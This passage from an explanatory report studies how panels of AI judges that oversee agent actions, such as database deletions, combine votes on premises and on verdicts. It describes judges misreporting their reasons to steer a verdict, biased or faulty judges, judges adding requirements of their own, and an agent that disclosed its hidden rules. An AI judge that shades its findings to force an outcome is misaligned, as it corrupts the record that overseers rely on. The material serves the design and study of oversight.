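In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List define manipulation as any misreport that moves the panel's answer towards the judge's own. Their second theorem covers rules that accept all consistent judgments. Such a rule can be immune to manipulation only if it decides question by question and satisfies reinforcement monotonicity, meaning that the panel's answers stay the same when a judge switches to them. If the rule breaks reinforcement monotonicity, as averaging does, some judge can gain by misreporting its estimate on the question it cares about. If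 the rule doesn't decide question by question, some judge can gain by misreporting on a different question.

An expert in the earlier GDP example can do as judge 2 did and misreport one quantity to get the result it wants on another. If the panel multiplies the median forecasts of output per worker (€106,000) and the number of workers (26 million), it gets a GDP of €2,756 billion. Expert 1 actually expects 25 million workers and a GDP of €2,900 billion. By claiming to expect about 27.4 million workers, it becomes the median on that question and raises the panel's GDP forecast to about €2,900 billion.

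Their third theorem combines the second with the earlier impossibility result for numerical judgments. When three or more questions constrain one another, no rule immune to manipulation can meet that result's other conditions, which include consistent answers and equal treatment of judges. Taking the median on each question avoids manipulation but can give inconsistent forecasts. Dietrich and List add that judges may not manipulate even when they can, because they may know too little about the others' views or may care about being truthful.

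### Judges who all want the right verdict

So far each judge has wanted the panel to adopt its own opinion. Overseers might instead all want the panel to reach the correct verdict, and treat their findings as fallible evidence. Even then, honest answers aren't always the best way to reach that verdict.

Suppose 40% of requests are authorised and, independently, 40% are reversible. Judge 2, with a competence of 0.7, again finds the deletion authorised but irreversible. Its evidence raises the probability of authorisation from 40% to 61%. But if judge 2 answers no on "reversible", its answer on "authorised" can change the verdict only when the other two judges split on authorisation and both accept "reversible". If judge 2 answers yes on "authorised" in that case, each condition has two votes for it and one against. Each is then 61% likely to hold, but the probability that both hold is only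 37%, so the panel would approve the deletion and probably be wrong. Judge 2 therefore helps the panel by answering no on "authorised", even though it believes the deletion is authorised.

One solution is to choose a voting rule under which judges do best by reporting honestly. Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014), in *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, looked for rules that make full use of the judges' evidence when everyone wants true answers. In some but not all cases, the panel should use a quota rule, which accepts each premise if its share of yes votes exceeds a set level.

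The database panel illustrates both possibilities. If each condition holds for 60% of requests, a simple majority on each premise is the best rule, and judges who want the correct verdict can do no better than answer honestly. If each holds for 40%, the best rule is to approve when at least five of the three judges' six answers are yes. This isn't a quota rule, because two votes for "authorised" are enough only if "reversible" has three. The panel is right 86% of the time under this rule, compared with 84% under a majority on each premise. To use the best rule, the company has to know how common good requests are and change the rule when that changes.

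De Clippel and Eliaz (2015) object to designing a rule for each situation, partly because of that need for information. In *Premise-based versus outcome-based information aggregation*, they instead keep the voting threshold fixed and let the judges adapt their answers to it. They proved that premise-level voting can then do at least as well as verdict-level voting for any decision rule and any threshold above one half but short of unanimity. In the proof, the judges answer as the outcome-oriented judges do. Those who would have voted to approve submit answers that imply approval, and those who would have voted to reject submit answers that imply rejection. Premise-level voting can therefore reproduce any equilibrium of verdict-level voting in which the judges all use the same strategy, and it sometimes allows a better one.

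In one example, an action should pass if it meets at least two of three criteria. In 40% of cases it meets only the first and third, and in another 30% it meets only the first or only the third. When it meets both the first and third, each judge notices both half the time and otherwise misses one of them. In all other cases the judges see the truth. Three honest judges reach the wrong verdict in 12.5% of cases if they vote on each criterion and in 20% if they vote on the verdict. When voting on the verdict, they can approve at random a fifth of the actions in which they notice only the first or only the third criterion, but this lowers the error rate only to 17.2%. Voting on each criterion works better because the panel can combine one judge's observation that the action meets the first criterion with another's that it meets the third.

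The advantage almost always becomes negligible on very large panels if the judges receive independent evidence. The earlier finding that a large panel voting on the verdict rejects nearly every legitimate request when competence is 0.7 does not apply here, because de Clippel and Eliaz let the judges correct for the problem. An honest judge votes to approve 49% of requests that meet both conditions and 21% of those that meet one. If each judge also approved a random fifth of the requests it would otherwise reject, these rates would rise to 59% and 37%. The majority on a large panel would then be right about both kinds of request.

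AI judges that answer the question in their prompt are unlikely to make such corrections, but their operator can. Since 49% and 21% lie on either side of 35%, a company could let the judges vote honestly and approve a request whenever more than 35% of them vote to approve. This works well only on large panels. With 11 judges, it would approve 87% of legitimate requests but also 18% of those that meet only one condition, compared with 85% and 7% for majority votes on each premise. Shared errors would also prevent a real panel from approaching the accuracy that the theory predicts in the limit.

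Judges are harder to keep honest when the answer to one premise limits the possible answers to another. In Bozbay (2015), *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues*, one combination of answers is impossible, but a judge's evidence can still point to it. Suppose the company's software makes it impossible for a deletion to be both unauthorised and irreversible. A judge with evidence of both must misreport one of them, because the ballot allows only possible combinations. If the judges want to be right about both premises, no rule makes honest voting efficient. If they care only about the verdict, such a rule exists only in rare cases, and it must require every judge to accept both premises before the panel does. With three judges who are right 60% of the time, the rule works if both premises hold in 20% of cases and each holds alone in 40%, but not if the figures are 30%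 and 35%. Much of the difficulty comes from the ballot, so a company could let judges report conflicting evidence and have its software find the most probable consistent answer.

### Bias without intent

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI judges misreport their reasons to secure a verdict. The theory of incentives may not apply to a model that has no stable preference about the result. But a judge can still change the verdict by misreporting its reasons, even unintentionally, because the opportunity depends only on how the panel counts the answers. For example, a model with an overall impression that a deletion is risky may find fault with the authorisation as well as the backup. It would then give the same answers as a judge who lied to get a rejection. Someone who deliberately influenced a judge could exploit the same weakness.

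Even one judge that does this can have a large effect. Suppose three judges each have a competence of 0.7, and one of them answers no to both premises whenever it would reject the deletion, while the other two answer honestly. In two thirds of the cases where the two methods would give different verdicts, that judge is one of the two objectors and turns the approval into a rejection. The panel then approves 53% of requests that meet both conditions, down from 61%, and 13% of those that meet only one, down from 17%. A second biased judge lowers these figures to 49% and 11%, the same as under verdict-level voting.

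This bias reduces wrong approvals, but it also makes the panel's recorded reasons less reliable, and under the rule for blocking sabotage it lets more sabotage through. An operator could ask about each premise in a separate conversation, without stating the decision rule or asking for a verdict. The judge would then have less opportunity to fit its reasons to a conclusion, although a question about authorisation already suggests which answer favours approval. Scoring judges on each premise in cases with known answers may also help, since a judge selected only for its verdicts can do well while giving poor reasons.

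### Faulty judges and robust averages

A judge can also distort the result by malfunctioning. Acharya and colleagues analyse panels that average numerical scores, where a faulty judge might return only zeros or give almost everything top marks. In their model, judge *i* fails with probability *αᵢ*, and its scores when it fails have an average of *μᵢ*. If the true score is *y* and the judges are otherwise unbiased, the expected average of *N* judges is

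*y* + (1/*N*) Σᵢ *αᵢ*(*μᵢ* − *y*)

Suppose the true score is 4 out of 5 and one of three judges always returns 0. The expected average is then 4 − 4/3, or about 2.7. Acharya and colleagues prove that the error has no upper limit, however many judges there are, because one judge's faulty scores can be far enough from the truth to outweigh all the others. This holds only if the software accepts scores outside the permitted range, such as 1,000 out of 5. If it rejects them, the error is limited but can still be large enough to change a verdict.

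The proposed alternative, RoPoLL, replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from the judges' sets of scores. In a panel of three, it tolerates one faulty judge but not two. Taking an ordinary median on each attribute also resists extreme scores, but it can miss a judge whose scores are plausible separately but odd together. For example, if the true scores on two attributes are both 2.5, a judge who reports 0 and 5 stays within the scale on each attribute but is far from the other judges overall.

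Acharya and colleagues tested RoPoLL on three benchmarks, deliberately corrupting up to half the scores. It did better than averaging on every type of biased corruption. Its advantage was about 19% for faults spread across several attributes and up to a thousandfold when corrupted scores could be extremely large. When the judges were imprecise but not biased, averaging did better.

A majority vote on a yes/no question is already a median, so no single answer can outweigh all the others, but a judge stuck on one answer can still do considerable harm. The table shows how often a panel of three approves a request when its working judges have a competence of 0.7 and make independent errors.

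| Panel | Both conditions hold: premise-level | Both hold: verdict-level | One condition holds: premise-level | One holds: verdict-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three working judges | 61% | 49% | 17% | 11% |
| One judge always says yes | 83% | 74% | 46% | 38% |
| One judge always says no | 24% | 24% | 4% | 4% |

A judge that always says yes more than doubles the rate of wrong approvals under either method. If one judge always says no, the two methods always give the same verdict, because the panel then approves only if both other judges accept both premises.

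The geometric median doesn't protect a panel against judge 2's lie. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the honest answers in the database example are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their geometric median is about (0.79, 0.79), which rounds to yes on both premises, so the panel approves. If judge 2 falsely answers no on "authorised", its point moves to (0, 0) and the median to about (0.21, 0.79), so the panel rejects. Robust averages reduce the influence of answers far from the rest, but that false answer is the same as judge 3's honest one.

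## How reliable are AI judges' answers on separate criteria?

Premise-level voting depends on judges assessing each premise accurately. The earlier calculations gave every judge the same competence on every premise, usually 0.7. Real judges are better at some questions than others, and their answers can depend on how the operator asks. Most of the evidence comes from judges that grade written answers, but one benchmark tests judges on the logs of coding agents.

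### Accuracy on single criteria

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built that benchmark from 2,458 yes/no criteria. Each criterion comes with a research report or a coding agent's log, and human annotators labelled whether the output meets it. One criterion is that the agent read a file before editing it, and another is that it kept its hidden instructions secret. These criteria are closer to an overseer's premises than most grading criteria, because the judge has to find the answer in logs that average 49,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

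Peng and colleagues score judges by balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones. A judge that guesses gets 50%. Of the 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on the research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on the coding logs, with 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the logs, so the best judges were about as accurate as people.

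| Judge | Requested task | Planning | Tool use | Rules | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 92.6% | 89.7% | 88.9% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.5% | 82.7% | 81.8% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 87.8% | 72.1% | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0% | 80.1% | 59.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |

A judge's overall score is a poor guide to how well it judges a particular premise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matches GPT-5.4 on the requested task but is almost 18 points behind on tool use. A company that wants a judge to decide whether deletions are reversible should therefore test it on that question.

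Even the best of these judges would often get at least one condition of a long rule wrong. If a judge is right about each condition 89% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it is right about all six conditions of a rule only about half the time. When judges are right less than half the time, a large panel voting on the verdict tends to reject good requests, as shown earlier. Newer models may do better, but real policies are harder to judge than the benchmark, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous, combined several conditions or depended on missing information.

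The judges' two main mistakes were accepting partial evidence and adding requirements of their own. Gemini, for instance, passed an agent that had edited a file without reading it first, apparently because the agent had just created the file. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right software filter, because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. GPT-5.4 was strict on the coding logs but lenient on the research reports, so an operator can't correct for a judge's strictness with a single fixed adjustment.

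In coding, the errors of Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 20.6% on average, though that is still more than chance would produce. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges who each err 13% of the time would overlap by about 7%.

On some criteria, people disagree about the right answer. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages, which are short descriptions of a change to a program. Six people had rated each of 400 commit messages from 0 to 4 on how well it explained what had changed, and separately on how well it explained why. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of messages for "what" and 21% for "why". On almost half the messages, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

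Some disagreement is normal on a five-point scale. But a judge's competence on a premise is its probability of giving the correct answer, which means little if no correct answer exists. He and colleagues instead compared each judge's scores with the median human score, and one human's scores with the median of the others. The best judge from each of the three original studies did worse than the humans overall.

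*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that in safety grading, too, judges were less reliable on some criteria than on others. They were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another. The study suggests that AI judges are better suited to detecting clear, surface-level signals than to answering questions that depend on context, so "Does a backup of this table exist?" is probably a safer premise for them to vote on than "Is this deletion appropriate?"

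### Dividing one judgment into several

Making a judge check smaller points before giving its verdict can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the points. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges whether a reference answer supported a candidate answer fully, partly or not at all. A holistic prompt instructed the judge to assess the whole answer for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail. A second prompt instructed it to list the claims in the candidate and check each one against the reference. A third instructed it to list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covered them. In every version, one call to the model returned one verdict.

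Zhang used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two candidate answers per question. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts, and QAMPARI has questions with long lists of answers. For both, one candidate was a copy of the reference answer and the other contained only half of the answers. For TruthfulQA, the second candidate was a wrong answer, typically a common misconception.

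| Dataset | Whole answer | Claims in the candidate | Claims in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.25% |
| QAMPARI | 99.75% | 92.75% | 99.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 96.75% | 97.75% | 97.25% |

Across four judges, holistic judging was more accurate than checking the candidate's claims by 7.25 to 15.5 points on ASQA and by 1.75 to 7 points on QAMPARI. On TruthfulQA, checking the candidate's claims was more accurate by 0.5 to 3.25 points, although the difference was statistically significant for only two judges. Zhang tried checking the reference's claims with three judges, and on ASQA it was 12.5 to 21.25 points more accurate than holistic judging.

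The direction of the check matters because an incomplete answer can be right about everything it mentions, so a judge that checks only the candidate's claims can miss what was left out. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of ASQA's partial answers when it worked from the candidate and 87% when it worked from the reference. An overseer could make the same mistake by confirming every statement in a deletion request without noticing that the request never mentions a backup. Questions taken from the company's policy avoid this because they cover the backup whether or not the agent mentions it.

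Zhang's labels reward completeness, which favours the third prompt on ASQA. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but incomplete, the order reversed. Checking the candidate's claims came first by one or two answers, and checking the reference's claims came last. The sample is small and has one annotator, but it shows that the best way to divide a judgment depends on what the verdict is supposed to mean.

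Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that AI judges did not consistently agree with people more closely on separate criteria than on overall scores. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both old models by now, grade essays and answers to instructions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model and the human raters rank the work in the same order and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. On one essay question, GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on four of five separate criteria than on the overall score. On the other two questions, it agreed less closely on all eight criteria. For following instructions, τ was 0.536 on overall scores and 0.464 on separate yes/no questions.

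Huynh and colleagues suggest that dividing a rubric helps when the overall question is complicated, as it was for the first essay question, and adds needless complexity when it isn't. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the model's overall scores were compared with people's overall scores, while its answers on each criterion were compared with people's answers on that criterion, and some of those may be harder to match.

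The strongest result in favour of criteria comes from research on search engines. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi (2025) had a model grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3, separately for exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit. The model then gave a final label based on a further prompt containing the query, the passage and the four grades. On three datasets, these labels improved the ranking of search systems compared with asking for relevance directly, and the method worked well even with a small model.

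A ranking averages over thousands of labels, so it can improve even if many individual labels are wrong, but a gate would not work with that many errors. The final prompt also let the model reread the passage, so the label didn't have to follow from the four grades. Farzi's alternative method is closer to premise-level voting. It adds up the grades and uses a fixed table to convert the total to a label. For example, a total of 10 to 12 gives the top label.

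Rewriting a rubric as a list of smaller criteria may change AI judges' agreement with people very little. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, the five judges scored the same material under each benchmark's original guidelines and under a list of smaller criteria made from them. Their agreement with people did not detectably change on any of the three datasets.

### One question per conversation, or several

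Once a company has chosen its premises, it can put them to a judge together or one at a time. In Huynh and colleagues' test of instruction-following, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 0.464 to 0.167, and Llama's from 0.445 to 0.166, when the models answered all the questions about a response in one call. The models then heavily favoured "yes". If a yes means a condition for deletion holds, a judge with this habit would approve too many deletions.

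Peng and colleagues also found large drops in accuracy on the coding logs. GLM-5.1 scored 35 points lower with five criteria in one call than with one, and every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five. The individual figures are uncertain because the sample had only about 170 coding criteria, of which perhaps 30 were unsatisfied. On the research reports, putting four criteria in each call changed scores by less than two points in either direction.

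Rao and Callison-Burch ran the largest comparison of judging one criterion at a time with judging the whole rubric at once, and found little difference. Three language models judged texts from nine human-rated sets both ways, giving a separate answer on each criterion each time. The two methods' accuracy was within five points in 16 of the 27 comparisons, seven were inconclusive, and four showed a significant difference. Seeing the whole rubric raised accuracy by about six points for both GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on a set of learner essays, but lowered Luna's by 5.3 points on answers to general questions and Gemini's by 4.5 on a set of assistant replies.

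The length of the material could explain much of the conflict. The longest text in Rao and Callison-Burch's graded sets was 1,114 words, while a coding log is many times longer and its evidence is scattered across tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. Overseers review material more like the coding logs, so separate questions are the safer choice. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many calls for separate questions but paid only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

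Overall accuracy can also stay similar while many individual answers change. Luna changed its answer to 24.3% of the questions when it saw the whole rubric. Some of that is ordinary variation, since two runs with the same prompt differed on 11 of 82 questions in a spot check. Either way, two panels with the same average accuracy can disagree about whether a particular deletion is reversible.

### Asking the same judge again

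An operator can also ask one judge the same question several times and take the majority answer. Let *p* be the probability that a single run answers a particular criterion correctly. The majority of *k* runs, for odd *k*, is then right with probability

Σⱼ C(*k*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, for *j* from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *k* runs are right. If *p* is 0.7, nine runs are right 90% of the time. If *p* is 0.3, they are right only 10% of the time. Repetition makes a judge's more common answer more certain, whether or not that answer is correct.

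Peng and colleagues show both effects in GPT-OSS-120B, which judged each of the coding criteria nine times. On 80.2% of the criteria, it was right in more than half of its runs, and majority voting soon corrected its occasional mistakes. On the other 19.8%, a single run was right 10.5% of the time, a majority vote of three runs 6.5% and a majority vote of seven 2.4%. A majority vote of all nine was necessarily wrong on these criteria, because Peng and colleagues used the same nine runs to sort them. The judge's overall score rose by 0.6 points with three votes but fell to 3.6 points below its starting level with nine. The five other judges gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points from nine votes, usually with most of the gain coming from the first three to five.

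An operator therefore can't tell from a judge's average accuracy how much repetition will help. Suppose one judge has a 78% chance of being right on every criterion. Taking the majority of nine votes raises its accuracy to 97%. Another judge also averages 78%, but it is right 95% of the time on four fifths of the criteria and 10% of the time on the rest. Nine votes raise its accuracy only to 80%, and on the hard criteria a clear majority of its votes will almost always be wrong. If one of those criteria concerns a particular kind of backup, repeated voting would make the panel's mistake look well supported. A different model can correct the mistake only if it doesn't make the same one.

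### Clearer wording

When judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. But in *Agreement Without Alignment*, clearer rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but not more with people. An editing model produced these rubrics by rewriting the passages on which five judges had disagreed, based on the reasons they gave. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of passages chosen at random from the rest of the rubric.

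On news summaries, the targeted edits raised a standard measure of agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, while the random edits left it almost unchanged. Agreement with human experts, measured by Kendall's τ, changed by only −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the medical conversations and the chat replies, neither kind of agreement showed a change that met the study's standard for an effect. On the summaries and the chat replies, agreement with people was slightly higher with the random edits than with the targeted ones, but the differences could be due to chance.

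An editor that sees only the judges' answers cannot know what the human experts meant. If half the judges think "authorised" requires written permission and half accept a spoken order, the editor can increase agreement by choosing either meaning. Only the company can say which one it intended. Disagreement among judges still helps find unclear criteria, but a person has to decide how to clarify them.

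### Halo effects

A judge can also get a premise wrong because of its view of something else. In the halo effect, which psychologists have studied in people since at least 1920, a rater's overall impression influences the scores on separate qualities. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of AI judging, notes that language models often conflate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

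Peng and colleagues give an example of how this might look in oversight. A coding agent had hidden instructions never to reveal secrets such as passwords and never to mention this rule. When the user asked for a secret key, the agent refused but explained the rule. The judge had to decide whether the agent had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions, and it answered yes because the agent had refused to reveal the key. The agent's good behaviour on one requirement apparently led the judge to pass it on another that it had broken.

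Halo effects are hard to measure because good work tends to be good in several ways at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) removed the correlation that a statistical model of the essay scores could explain, then measured the correlation that remained between each rater's scores for different traits. This averaged 0.264 across the 12 AI judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters had almost none on one set of essays (0.00 to 0.07) but reached 0.26 elsewhere. On average, the AI judges thus had about as strong a halo effect as the more affected human raters. Zhu found a much lower correlation between one judge's errors when it checked whether short answers contained simple claims, so factual premises may reduce the effect.

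In the earlier calculations, the two voting methods conflicted less often when answers on separate criteria were correlated. A panel whose judges have a strong halo effect can therefore look more consistent without being more accurate.

Rao and Callison-Burch ask about criteria separately by default, partly to avoid halo effects. This may not be enough, because the judge still sees the whole output each time. An operator could show the judge only the material that bears on each premise, such as the backup records but not the agent's explanation of why the deletion is urgent. This could leave out relevant evidence, so the operator would have to test whether it improves accuracy.

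### When the stated reason did not produce the verdict

A stated reason is faithful if it helped produce the answer it accompanies. Under verdict-level voting, a judge could reject a deletion because it distrusts the agent and then cite the missing backup. Premise-level voting solves part of this problem, because when software derives the verdict from the votes on the premises, those votes are the panel's reasons by definition. But a judge may still vote "not reversible" because it distrusts the agent.

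A judge's explanation sometimes contradicts its answer. In a check before the main experiment, *Agreement Without Alignment* used a medical criterion that a response meets only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. The test response consisted entirely of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the response asked follow-up questions and should therefore fail, but then marked the criterion as met. The software recorded that wrong answer, even though a person reading the explanation would have learned the right one. The negative wording probably caused the error. An operator could instead ask "did the response request more information?" and let software reverse the answer.

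Contradictions between a judge's answers on the criteria and its overall verdict are harder to identify. The clinical-trial study described earlier could count them because it had an explicit policy, which most rubrics lack. Huynh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's overall essay scores with its own scores on separate criteria and found a τ of 0.76 to 0.84. Human scores matched less closely, at 0.59 to 0.68, but different people had given the two kinds of score. A mismatch might also mean that the judge gives some criteria more weight than others, which isn't a contradiction.

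The order of the output also matters. In Zhang's experiment, every prompt asked the judge to write its verdict before its list of claims. Unless the judge had worked through the claims before it began to answer, the list could only justify a verdict it had already given. Asking for the checks first lets them influence the verdict, though it doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, an official grading prompt that asks for an explanation before the verdict matched doctors' judgments on medical conversations less well than a prompt that asked only for a score. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the explanation may not be the cause.

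Higher-rated reasoning also doesn't imply better verdicts. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict how the European Court of Human Rights had decided 22 freedom of expression cases. Law students rated the thoroughness of the model's reasoning at 4.45 out of 5 when the prompt included a legal expert's step-by-step guide, and 3.95 when it didn't. The model predicted 17 of the 22 decisions correctly with the guide and 18 without it. Always answering "violation" would also have been right 17 times. A one-case difference means nothing, but the higher ratings clearly didn't come with much better predictions.

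Most of the model's reasoning was also hidden. The model averaged 1,700 to 3,550 tokens of internal reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, but the provider returned at most a short summary. Without the guide, that summary was empty in half the cases. The written assessment the students rated may therefore differ from the reasoning that led to the prediction.

None of this directly tests whether a judge's reasons are faithful. A direct test would change one fact and leave the rest of the case alone. If an operator removes the mention of a backup from the record of a deletion request, a judge that answers from the evidence should change its answer on "reversible" but not on "authorised". The operator could also add something irrelevant, such as a polite note from the agent. If the judge's answers change but its explanation doesn't mention the note, the explanation has left out something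 that affected the result.

### An experiment that would compare the two levels

None of these experiments combines one panel's votes on both the premises and the overall verdict. They change only how an operator questions a judge. A better experiment would have every judge on a panel answer each premise in a separate conversation, then read the policy and give only an overall verdict in another. Software would compute three results for each request.

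- **A:** Premise-level voting on the separate answers.
- **B:** Verdict-level voting, with software working out each judge's verdict from the same answers.
- **C:** Verdict-level voting on the overall verdicts that the judges gave directly.

A and B use the same answers, so any difference between them comes from whether the panel votes on reasons or on verdicts. B and C both count verdicts, so any difference between them comes from how the operator questioned the judges and how well the judges applied the rule. An experiment that compared only A with C would mix the two effects.

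The requests would need known answers on every premise and should include deletions that meet both conditions, only the first, only the second and neither. The researchers could then report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately for each combination and weight them by how common that combination is in practice. They could also include pairs of requests that differ in a single fact, to test the faithfulness of the judges' answers with the same data.

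The experiment would have to be large because A and B usually agree. If A were right in 60% of their disagreements, a standard statistical test would need about 200 disagreements for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three judges with a competence of 0.7, A and B would disagree 200 times in about 3,000 requests if the judges' errors were independent, or in about 7,000 with the shared errors in the earlier example.

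Researchers could begin with the data Rao and Callison-Burch have released, which contain each judge's answer on every criterion and the human labels. The data include 121 chemistry answers with about seven yes/no criteria each. If researchers added the rule that a chemistry answer passes only if it meets every criterion, they could compute A and B without new calls to a model. The sample is too small to show which method is more accurate, but it would give a first measurement of how often they conflict. *Agreement Without Alignment* collected criterion answers and overall scores from the same five judges, but used them only to choose which criteria to edit and to supply examples. Those data would be less useful for comparing accuracy because no fixed rule connects the smaller criteria to the overall score.

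## Should a panel's verdict have to follow from its reasons?

Even if an experiment showed which method was more accurate, a company might have other grounds for choosing between them. Philosophers and lawyers, thinking mostly of courts and legislatures, have argued about whether it is worse for a group to contradict its own findings or to overrule most of its members.

### *Arizona v. Fulminante*

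The two methods conflicted in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). Oreste Fulminante was a suspect in the murder of his stepdaughter in Arizona. While in federal prison for another crime, he confessed to a fellow inmate, a paid FBI informant who had offered to protect him from other prisoners in exchange for the truth. An Arizona court convicted Fulminante and sentenced him to death, but the state's supreme court held that the informant had coerced the confession and that Fulminante should get a new trial without it.

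The justices in Washington disagreed on three questions: whether the informant had coerced the confession, whether using a coerced confession could ever be a "harmless error", and whether the error was harmless in this case, meaning the state could show beyond reasonable doubt that it made no difference. If the confession was coerced, Fulminante should get a new trial unless such errors can be harmless and this one was.

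| Justices | Coerced? | Can such errors be harmless? | Harmless here? | Result of their own views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | New trial |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | Conviction stands |
| Souter | No | Yes | No position | Conviction stands |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands |
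| Majority | Yes (5 to 4) | Yes (5 to 4) | No (5 to 3) | Conviction stands (5 to 4) |

The majorities on the three questions imply a new trial, but only four justices held views that led to one. Kennedy settled the conflict by voting for a new trial, which won by five to four. He still thought the confession had not been coerced, but he accepted the finding of the five justices who thought it had. He did this "in the interests of providing a clear mandate" to the Arizona court in a capital case. If he had followed his own view, that court would have had to let the conviction stand, even though the opinions showed that most of the justices thought the confession was coerced and its use harmful.

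*Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello 2017) gives the simplified version common in the literature, in which three judges decide whether the confession was coerced and whether it affected the outcome. This version preserves the conflict but leaves out how much the issue-by-issue result depended on justices answering questions that their own views made irrelevant. Every justice except Scalia did so. For example, White's group thought that a coerced confession always requires a new trial, so they had no need to answer the third question. If those four had declined to answer it, the vote would have been three to one that the error was harmless, and the majorities on the issues would have upheld the conviction.

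### Pettit's argument for binding reasons

Pettit thinks a group should let its accepted reasons determine its decisions, because otherwise nobody can hold it to account. He argues that citizens are safe from arbitrary state power only if they can ask for the reasons behind a decision, challenge them and expect a fair hearing. This requires a government to be what he calls conversable, meaning that others can take its words at face value and use them to criticise what it does later.

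To show what goes wrong when a verdict doesn't follow from its reasons, Pettit imagines that he consists of three selves deciding whether to buy a Volvo. His economic self wants a car but finds Volvos too expensive. His ecological self thinks a Volvo is the best car available but would prefer not to have a car. His social self wants a car and thinks it should be a Volvo. If he followed the majority on each question, including whether to buy, he would say that he should get a car and that a Volvo is the best one for him, but he would refuse to buy it, and nobody could reason with him about it.

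Pettit also argues that verdict-level voting makes the result depend on something irrelevant. Two panels reviewing the same deletion show what he means.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 accepts | Both premises | Both premises |
| Judge 2 accepts | "Authorised" only | Both premises |
| Judge 3 accepts | "Reversible" only | Neither premise |
| Vote on each premise | 2 to 1 in favour | 2 to 1 in favour |
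| Verdict-level result | Reject | Approve |

Each premise has the same support on both panels. The panels differ only in how much the two majorities overlap, which isn't a fact about the deletion. If the judges are equally competent, the overlap isn't indirect evidence about the deletion either, unless a judge's errors on the two premises are linked.

The argument is stronger when a panel makes many decisions. Pettit points out that any group with a lasting purpose builds up a record of judgments, which limits what it can consistently say later. Suppose one panel reviews three deletions. Judge 2 thinks a week-old backup is too old to make a deletion reversible, and judge 3 doesn't accept a chat message as authorisation. Judge 1 accepts both, and all three accept a signed order or a fresh backup.

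| Request | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Verdict-level result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message, fresh backup | Approve | Approve | Reject | Approve |
| Signed order, week-old backup | Approve | Reject | Approve | Approve |
| Chat message, week-old backup | Approve | Reject | Reject | Reject |

An engineer who saw the first two approvals would conclude that the panel accepts chat messages and week-old backups, and would be surprised by the third result. Under premise-level voting, the panel approves all three requests, so its decisions can serve as precedents.

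The drawback is that a mistaken precedent affects every later case. If chat messages are easy to forge, judge 3 was right, and a panel bound by its earlier finding will keep approving forged orders. Ottonelli (2010), in *What Does the Discursive Paradox Really Mean for Democracy?*, similarly argues that protection against tyranny doesn't require collective consistency. A successful challenge has to make a body change its position, so a body that never contradicted its past judgments would be immune to challenge. This is a good objection to treating old findings as permanent, but Pettit only requires a group to either act on its reasons or adjust when someone shows that they are wrong.

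### Kornhauser and Sager's objections

Kornhauser and Sager reply that when reasons and outcomes conflict, a group can't be consistent in the way an ideal individual can. It has to give something up, and the general value of consistency doesn't determine what that should be. They think it depends on the kind of decision.

Reasons matter least when a group is combining preferences. In one of Kornhauser and Sager's examples, three friends choose between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, but Patricia prefers the bistro's and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane also prefers the ribs but wants to go to the bistro because it is closer. A majority thinks food should decide, and a majority prefers the ribs, yet two of the three want to go to the bistro. Sending them to the rib restaurant for the sake of consistency would be absurd. This objection to premise-level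 voting doesn't apply to AI overseers, because they judge facts about an action.

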